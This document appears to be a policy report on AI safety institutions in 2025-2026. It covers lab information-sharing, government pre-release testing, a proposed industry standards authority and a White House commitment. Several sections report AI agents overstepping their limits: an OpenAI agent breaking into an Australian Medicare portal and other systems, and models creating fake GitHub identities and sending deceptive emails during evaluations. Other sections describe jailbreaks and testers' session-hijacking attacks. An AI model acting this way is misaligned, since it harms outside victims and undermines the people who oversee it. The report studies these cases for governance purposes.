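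OpenAI and Anthropic had apparently improved their defenses. But Google was part of the same effort, and Meta had signed the same agreement, so both could have received whatever the others knew. Perhaps they were slower to act on it, or perhaps the defenses worked because each lab knew its own customers, and that knowledge doesn't transfer easily. Blocking accounts also has limits. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that copiers can also buy records of conversations from third parties, which is much harder to stop.

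### What government testers found

Government institutes have produced better evidence than the Forum. The UK AISI and CAISI have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2024 they published joint reports on two of those models. In September 2025 both companies described later tests and gave their first detailed account of what they had changed as a result.

| Test | Access given | Flaws found | Fixes | What became public |
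|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both institutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (2024) | Models before release | US testers got past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases | None described | Joint reports with test scores |
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Early access, then the released product | Two security flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session | Within one business day | OpenAI's summary |
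| UK AISI, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse (2025) | Unreleased safeguards and models without them | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses | Engineering and policy changes for some | OpenAI's summary |
| Both institutes, Anthropic's misuse filters (2025) | Successive versions of the filters, unprotected models, internal documents | Several methods of attack, including one that worked across many kinds of request | Patches and a redesign of the filters | Anthropic's summary |

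The ChatGPT Agent case comes closest to a complete chain from new safety information to a fix. ChatGPT Agent can use websites on a person's behalf, including sites where that person has logged in. OpenAI had initially thought its other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI itself, and their attack succeeded about half the time. The danger was new to OpenAI, and the warning reached people who could fix the flaws, which they did within a day. Without the warning, OpenAI would presumably have left the flaws alone for longer.

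Anthropic's redesign is also good evidence, because a company with a minor problem has more reason to patch a system than to rebuild it. Unlike ordinary customers, the testers could compare protected and unprotected versions of a model and see how strongly the filters reacted to each attempt. They also had no competing product, so the lab could show them its defenses without revealing them to a rival.

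However, the companies wrote these summaries themselves and had an incentive to choose successes. The fixes were also a small burden compared with delaying a release, and neither company reported holding back a model because of an institute's findings. The institutes wrote the 2024 reports and included unflattering results, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic did anything about the safeguards that failed.

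CAISI's access widened in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It can now test at least one company outside the Forum. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House was publicly urging it to. These agreements are evidence only of access. The public may never learn what the testers find or whether the labs fix it.

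Published test results can reach other governments through industry. In April 2026 the UK AISI reported how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks in a simulated network. Meserole, the head of an industry consortium, cited the result to American lawmakers in the June testimony.

Governments and labs can also disagree about how serious a flaw is. On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that did not work in general, and it restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along. Information about the flaw had clearly reached someone with the power to act and changed a major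 decision, but the two sides had no agreed way to judge the flaw's severity.

Hersman argues for a permanent center where governments and labs would exchange information about threats. Labs know what their models can do, while intelligence agencies know more about who wants to misuse them, and much of that knowledge is classified. Most proposals focus on getting labs to tell governments more, but a lab that doesn't know which groups are seeking biological weapons, or how, may be testing its model against the wrong danger.

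### OpenAI's agents as a test of the channels

In 2026 several of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Gibson (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* that the best known was a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Such incidents are a good test of the channels for sharing safety information, because other labs needed to know that their agents might do the same and the victims needed to know that their systems had been breached.

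A breach in Australia is by far the best-documented case, because a senator asked for the government's correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from those pages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 0 |
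| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

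OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then found a way to make the server of another body's Medicare portal carry out its instructions. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

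*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese thought OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia about the incident. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Albanese also complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

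The dates show three separate delays. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and found out only by going back through billions of runs. No intermediary could have shortened that delay, because OpenAI had nothing to pass on yet. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, a delay that a reporting deadline might have prevented. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had written to an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours.

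Although slow and clumsy, this warning satisfies the four links better than anything the Forum has described. Services Australia did not know about the flaw, controlled the portal, and started repairs after its staff read the email. Staff had noticed nothing in the previous 12 weeks, so they probably would not have acted that month without the email. The warning went through an ordinary route for reporting software bugs, with no boundary organization involved.

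The email also contained the news that a leading lab's agent had attacked a government website on its own initiative. Australia's AI Safety Institute was the obvious body to tell, but it heard only after others had worked on the problem for days. A direct contact between OpenAI and the institute would have helped more than another general agreement to cooperate. American state law would not have got the news to the institute either. Incident reports under California's SB 53 go to the state's own emergency office, and a breach like this one may not have met the law's definition of an incident.

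Much less is on record about labs sharing safety information with each other. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in early August Meta became the third major lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. All three belong to the Forum. The breaches may not have happened in the order they were disclosed, so an early warning from one lab wouldn't necessarily have prevented any of them, but it could have led the others to search their own logs. If that happened, it would be an excellent example for the Forum to publish.

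The Forum issued a brief on security practices for AI agents on June 3, 16 days before the Medicare breach. The brief was too recent to have changed much, and since OpenAI is a member, its staff may well have known the practices already. The breach shows that a lab can belong to a group that writes such guidance and still let an agent operate on the open internet without its usual safeguards.

Journalists were another channel. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Within two weeks, OpenAI published six more incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety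 incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety problems. OpenAI may already have been preparing this, but the timing suggests that press coverage at least sped it up.

Public disclosure reaches every lab and government at once, including those outside the Forum, but it can come very late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four more incidents in October and had taken months to discover or disclose the two it rated critical.

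### The cases compared

| Case | New to the recipient? | Reached someone able to act? | Decision changed? | Would it have changed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members' exchange of flaws and threats | Not shown | Probably, by the Forum's account | Yes, by the Forum's account, with no examples | Not shown |
| Forum members' pooling on distillation | Details perhaps; the general problem was public | Yes, at OpenAI at least | OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, but perhaps for other reasons | Quite possibly, given the money at stake |
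| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, a fix within a day | Probably not as soon |
| Institutes' tests of Anthropic's filters | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Yes | Yes, patches and a redesign | Probably not as soon |
| Jailbreak behind the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable | Unclear | Yes, the US government | Yes, an 18-day withdrawal | Probably not |
| OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal | Yes | Yes, after a day and a half | Yes, repairs to the portal | Probably not that month |
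| Model breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as warnings to each other | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Reuters report on the German wiki forum | Yes, for the public | Yes, governments and other labs could read it | Perhaps, OpenAI's wider disclosure | Unclear |

Secrecy explains some of the missing details. But CAISI's work was also confidential while it was under way, and once the danger had passed, OpenAI described the flaws, the success rate and how long the fixes took.

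### Confidentiality and disclosure

The labs have a strong case for keeping some of this information private. Attackers could use a published collection of working jailbreaks, and the Forum plans to share some tools only privately because publishing them would be dangerous. Companies would also admit less if each admission could lead to a fine or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust and that its value "erodes quickly" once participants have these fears. INPO, the nuclear operators' body, keeps its plant ratings private for similar reasons.

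Critics answer that the public then has to take the companies' word for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify. This objection is especially strong for the Forum's reported improvements, because only the companies that benefit from the claim can check it.

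Secrecy can also favor large companies over small ones. In August 2026 the White House went over a confidential framework for evaluating frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Nolan also reported critics' concern that the government was quietly giving some companies a head start. The Forum's exchange could have the same effect, because a small lab outside it has to find on its own the flaws that six of the richest companies in the world share with each other.

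Much of this disagreement concerns different kinds of information. Attackers could use the text of a jailbreak, but they would gain little from knowing how many jailbreaks members reported last year, how many were new to at least one recipient, and how long a typical fix took. The Forum could publish those figures. It cites aviation as an industry to learn from, and American pilots already report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details and puts the reports in a public database.

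Removing names would protect the labs less than it protects pilots, because the Forum has only six members and readers could often guess which one had the problem. The Forum could instead wait a year before publishing, or let an outside auditor read the records and report the totals. The Medicare documents suggest that such details can be published safely. They included the exact hour of OpenAI's email and a general description of the flaw, and became public after the agency had been working on repairs for more than two months.

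## What happened when governments changed the terms

The US government changed its demands on AI safety bodies several times in 2025 and 2026, which helps show what each body depended on. When a government loses interest in a subject, a body that drops it too probably had no other principal keeping that work going, while a body that continues must have had someone else who wanted the work.

A before-and-after comparison can show which work stopped, but it is much weaker evidence about why. AI models improved quickly throughout the period, and by mid-2026 some had broken into outside computer systems, so governments and labs would have changed some of their behavior anyway. The same US administration was also responsible for every episode, so the episodes are not independent tests. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but there is no similar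 group that stayed under the old US AI policy. Britain is the closest comparison, but it was also reacting to the US government.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute depended on one president's policy. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, two days after an executive order on safe AI, and Congress never passed a law establishing it. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. That same month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

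| | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Reduce risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Test for security risks, evaluate foreign models, be industry's main contact in government, and resist burdensome foreign regulation |
| Leadership | Kelly as director until February 2025 | New leadership |
| Consortium | More than 200 organizations, with groups working on AI safety | Same consortium, which NIST renamed and redirected in May 2026 |
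| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic, from August 2024 | The same two, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 |

Testing survived these changes best. After the renaming, CAISI found the security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and it later gained access to more companies than its predecessor had. Both sides had reasons to continue. The labs got expert testing without showing their defenses to a competitor, and the government still wanted to know whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

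Work on fairness and social harm had no such protection. In March 2025, three months before the renaming, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement that dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from them and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. The civil society groups that cared most about the dropped subjects could object or leave, but they couldn't vote on the change and had no funding to withdraw.

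The renaming may also have affected what the public learns. The institute published its own findings on American models in 2024, but in 2025 the companies disclosed the flaws that CAISI found in their models. CAISI did publish a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This difference fits the new mandate, but there are too few cases to be sure of a pattern, and DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025 would have interested any administration.

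It is hard to say how much expertise CAISI lost, since outsiders have no consistent staff count from before and after. Paul Christiano, the institute's former head of AI safety, provided some continuity. He was advising CAISI in September 2026 while also sitting on the board of OpenAI's foundation, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The same account says some people in the industry doubted that CAISI had the resources for the testing that frontier models increasingly need.

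In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A Labour government made that change, so the move away from social harms was not only a result of Trump's election. But Britain also wanted good relations with the new administration, so its decision doesn't show what would have happened if Trump had lost.

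### A review framework that few people have read

After playing down safety for a year, the administration began to ask for more review of the most capable models. Trump signed executive order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on June 1, 2026, and OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework the next day, according to the dates in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

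The order set up a voluntary process with three steps, which the Federation of American Scientists describes:

1. National security officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models."
3. The government asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners," organizations that get to use it early.

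The administration finished the detailed framework on August 1 and presented it three days later at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described some of the contents using news reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Companies would hand over a nearly finished model, and the government would hold it in a secure environment, log who used it and limit access even for the developer's own staff.

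Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt from the review. This could help smaller developers, or hurt them if customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. The exemption would also cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

Before the order, the main American tester was CAISI, part of a civilian standards agency. The order let an intelligence agency decide which models to review. But the administration developed the framework during the same summer that it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Those events gave it a strong reason to focus on cyberattacks, whatever it thought of CAISI.

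More than 25 organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs and leaves everyone else to work without knowing what the framework says. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already complained in August that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," and it led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

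Other critics thought the process might be too strict. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the government was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. A nominally voluntary process can still work like a license if companies are afraid to refuse. Outsiders can't tell whether this one does without knowing the terms.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy also sued federal agencies over the framework. In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, Hale (2026) reported the allegation that the administration could be hiding corruption and the manipulation of AI systems. Such an allegation is hard to prove or refute when the process is secret.

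The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid a review. But this doesn't justify hiding how the government chooses trusted partners, which get early use of very powerful models and could gain a commercial advantage. The Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for choosing them. It also objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that government-funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and don't take developers' money, assess the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners.

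Guston's argument for a second principal works only if both principals can see what the agent does. Here only the executive branch and the invited companies can see the process. The public might never hear about it if reviewers found a serious flaw and a lab fixed it, or if officials approved a favored company's model after a careless review.

### American models and British testers

Soon after its founding in 2023, the UK AISI began testing leading labs' models before release, but this depended on the labs' permission. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Politico and Bloomberg that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official had confirmed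 it.

A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies." Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AISI. It announced that only some US organizations could use the model and that it was working with the government to give more American and foreign partners access.

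The UK AISI's staff, reputation and money did not protect its access to unreleased American models. Bloomberg described it as the world's best-funded government AI body, but no British law entitled it to that access. Anthropic also had more to fear from the US government, which had forced it to withdraw two models in June, than from the British government. The US government had no formal authority over the UK AISI, but like one of Guston's principals, it could cut off the resource the institute needed most, which was access to models.

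Nolan reports that in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during the institute's cybersecurity evaluations. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. These incidents could have made American officials more cautious about sharing a stronger model, but the official who spoke to Politico did not cite them as a reason.

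The effect of the request depends on how long it delays British testing. If the American review takes a month and British testers then get the model before its general release, they can still find flaws that the Americans missed. If they get it only after release, the lab may not learn of a flaw until criminals can already exploit it.

### A self-regulator that lost its overseer

The labs' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as a proposal for a body with government backing. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body that would test the most capable models before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry down if necessary. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees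 American brokers. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power.

The Trump administration was interested at first. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported within a week that the administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, experts thought the administration and the companies could soon agree on one.

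The White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (Stan, 2026). In 李's account, the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Both could be true, since officials may have listened to the two executives. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

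The three companies first asked for a federal role and went ahead without one when the government declined, so they did not design the body simply to escape oversight. A federal role might have restrained them, but it might also have protected them from antitrust lawsuits and bound their competitors. They were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for coordination on testing and audits in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

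The people planning the authority want it to do four main things:

- support testing by outsiders before a model's release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how labs should put their earlier voluntary promises into practice
- set qualifications for independent auditors

They had not decided in September whether the authority would also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. Its enforcement powers were also unclear. That is a serious gap, because the authority's main advantage over the Frontier Model Forum would be the power to make members do things they didn't want to do.

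Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though they could later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the standards for which models qualify. Membership rules were undecided, so a company might have to follow, or compete against, standards it had no part in writing.

The planners were considering leaders with government experience. Possible candidates included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan was a White House AI adviser until June 2026 and a venture capitalist before that. A former official can explain the government's concerns to the labs, but appointing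 one doesn't make the authority accountable to the government.

李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted the new authority would solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organization. Meyer and Rowan made a similar point about organizations in general. As of early December 2026, there was no report that the authority had opened, so it is too early to judge whether the person was right.

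### Why FINRA is different

FINRA is private and its member firms pay for it, so the comparison has some merit. But US law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to it. A broker that FINRA expels usually has to close, whereas a lab that left the planned authority, or was expelled from it, could keep selling its models.

FINRA also has an overseer, which the planned AI authority would not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties. If the largest brokers persuaded FINRA to adopt a rule that shut out small competitors, the SEC could reject it.

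| | FINRA | Planned AI authority | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all US brokers, by law | Three founders so far; membership rules undecided | Six companies that chose to sign |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, in most cases | No government agency | Each company sets up its own controls |
| Who checks compliance | FINRA's examiners, whom the SEC inspects | Outside auditors and perhaps the authority itself | Internal staff, an outside auditor and a board committee |
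| Penalty for a breach | A fine, suspension or expulsion | Undecided | None |

Government oversight can also protect self-regulators from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange to fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal among competitors, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those commissions. Labs that agreed among themselves to delay their models would lack this protection because no agency supervises such agreements.

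*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that FINRA's self-regulation "only works because the SEC oversees it." But oversight isn't enough by itself. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud until 2008, even though both the SEC and FINRA or its predecessor had examined his firm. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight.

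The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small exchange, has asked the SEC to approve standards under which companies would have their AI risk policies independently examined every year and would report on them publicly, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). An exchange needs the SEC's approval for its rules, so a public agency can question or reject the proposal. But a company that dislikes an exchange's rules can usually list its shares elsewhere.

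### The Joint Commitment

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on September 29, 2026. The administration also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

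1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems without authorization.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

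The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

The board committee could be useful because safety teams could take concerns to it that managers had ignored. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed security warnings from their own staff months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether a committee would have acted on those warnings depends on how independent its members are. The auditor poses a similar problem, because the commitment has each company find its own and sets no qualifications for the job.

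Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment had no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." The signatories included Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a public-private regulator. This suggests that the lack of an enforcer made the commitment easier to sign.

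The people at the White House disagreed about what they had achieved. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the commitment only "a start." Zuckerberg also told reporters it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

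The companies could face legal action for breaking the commitment, but they might also face it for keeping their promises. The morning after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, revealed that it was investigating potential harms from AI at several of the companies. It could in principle punish a company that deceived the public about its safety practices. But Austin recounts that Trump had earlier threatened the labs with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. Austin thinks the commitment's approval of regular meetings amounts to a soft antitrust waiver, which the administration could ignore if the companies used the meetings to agree on a delay.

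### The arguments over self-regulation

Supporters argue that companies can act faster than a legislature. Labs can revise a testing standard within weeks if they agree on it. Congress was at an impasse over AI in the fall of 2026, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete. Londono considers the Joint Commitment a positive step in many ways but acknowledges that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

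They also point to the labs' expertise. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. The labs do know their models best, but that is a better argument for involving their engineers than for leaving out a regulator. CAISI and the UK AISI have both found flaws the labs missed.

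Smaller companies worry that safety standards will become a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with those labs, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable because a large lab can spread the cost of an audit over far more customers.

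Other critics object that the public has no say. None of the published plans for the authority gives civil society a vote. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, which suggests that the officials and executives who favor speed are not simply doing what voters want.

Supporters' argument about Congress may also weaken after the new members elected in November 2026 take office in January. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI, where, in Trahan's words, it "can be seen and questioned." The agency could be the public overseer that the companies' authority lacks, but the bill had not become law by early December.

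## Which structural features go with influence

Features that could give a safety body more influence include a public overseer like the one in Trahan's bill, money from several sources, and staff who can run their own tests. Comparing AI bodies with those in other industries gives a rough idea of which features go with influence.

Influence here means a documented change, for better or worse, in a decision by a company or government. Joining a body, signing its guidance or learning from it doesn't count unless a decision also changed.

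### Seven features and how to code them

| Feature | "Yes" if | "Partly" if |
|---|---|---|
| Legal backstop | A law or regulator makes it costly to ignore what the body produces | The law gives companies a reason to use the body's work but doesn't require it |
| Right to non-public information | The body can make members hand over information or admit inspectors | Members provide it by an agreement they can end, or nobody verifies it |
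| Shared funding | No single side pays much more than half | Several sides pay, but the shares are unknown or one side probably dominates |
| Own technical staff | People the body pays can run tests or studies | Its staff write reports but depend on members for most technical work |
| Narrow scope | It deals with one kind of harm or one industry's safety | It deals with one law or a few related subjects |
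| Penalty | It has punished a member or got someone else to | Its rules include a penalty that it has never used |
| Publication | It publishes findings that outsiders can check, including unwelcome ones | It publishes only summaries, guidance or finished texts |

Under these definitions, permission counts for less than a right. A government institute that tests a lab's model by agreement is rated only "partly" for access to information, because the lab can end the agreement.

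### Ten bodies compared

In this table, "n/a" marks bodies that have no members to punish.

| Body | Legal backstop | Non-public information | Shared funding | Technical staff | Narrow scope | Penalty | Publication | Documented change in a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (nuclear power) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: the regulator shut a plant |
| Health Effects Institute | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | n/a | Yes | Not shown |
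| CGIAR forest program | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | n/a | Yes | Yes: permits for coffee farmers |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly: fewer accidents, but no named decision |
| CAISI | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | n/a | Partly | Yes: OpenAI fixed two flaws |
| UK AISI | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | n/a | Partly | Yes: Anthropic redesigned its filters |
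| JTC 21 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes: the EU postponed its rules |
| SC 42 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly: companies sought certificates |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Not known | Partly | Claimed, without details |
| Partnership on AI | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Not shown |

Having technical staff is the feature most closely associated with influence. Four of the five bodies with a "yes" for this feature changed a documented decision, compared with one of the other five. This makes sense because a body that relies on its members for technical work can usually pass on only what at least one member already knows. CAISI, by contrast, found a way to attack ChatGPT Agent that was new to OpenAI.

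Only INPO and JTC 21 have a clear legal backstop, and both influenced a government. The other three influential bodies had influence without one, but the fixes that the two government institutes got labs to make required fairly little work. No AI body in the table is known to have persuaded a lab to delay a release.

Shared funding and full publication don't go with influence. INPO gets its money from the operators it inspects and keeps its ratings private. The Health Effects Institute has both features and comes closest to Guston's ideal, but its best-known study came out after the government had made the decision the study concerned. Narrow scope isn't a reliable sign of influence either. C2PA, the content-labeling coalition, also has a narrow scope, but platforms whose owners helped steer it still failed to show viewers its labels.

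Several of these codings are doubtful:

- **JTC 21** changed the law's timetable by being late. That meets the definition of influence, but nobody would call it a transfer of knowledge.
- **Responsible Care** apparently prevented accidents, so its members must have done something differently. The economists who estimated the effect didn't trace it to particular decisions.
- **The Health Effects Institute** gets "partly" for a legal backstop because the law gave car companies a need for believable research but didn't punish them for ignoring the institute's.
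- **CAISI and the UK AISI** both worked on the tests that led Anthropic to redesign its filters, so they aren't fully independent cases.
- **The CGIAR program** gets "yes" for shared funding because CGIAR's money comes from many governments and foundations. Few of those donors had a stake in who grew coffee in Sumatra.

The result for technical staff depends heavily on whether JTC 21 counts as influential for delaying a law. If it does, five of the ten bodies are influential, and four of those five have technical staff. If influence were scattered at random, the chance of at least four having technical staff would be 26 in 252, or about 10%. If JTC 21 doesn't count, all four influential bodies have technical staff, and the chance of that is 5 in 210, or about 2%, so the result looks stronger. Checking seven features also makes it more likely that one will stand out by luck.

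### Pairs that differ in only a few ways

Comparing two similar bodies can help isolate a feature that goes with influence. The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum share four large members (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft), and neither has a legal backstop. The Forum says its members exchange jailbreaks and information about attackers. The Partnership's members have mostly advised it on drafts and provided case studies about themselves.

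The Forum and the Partnership differ in too many ways to attribute the Forum's exchanges about security flaws to its small, closed membership. The Forum also has a narrower scope, has no civil society members, and gets all its money from companies. It started seven years later, when models were more dangerous and labs had more to warn each other about. The Partnership wasn't set up to handle security flaws, so its lack of such exchanges isn't a failure.

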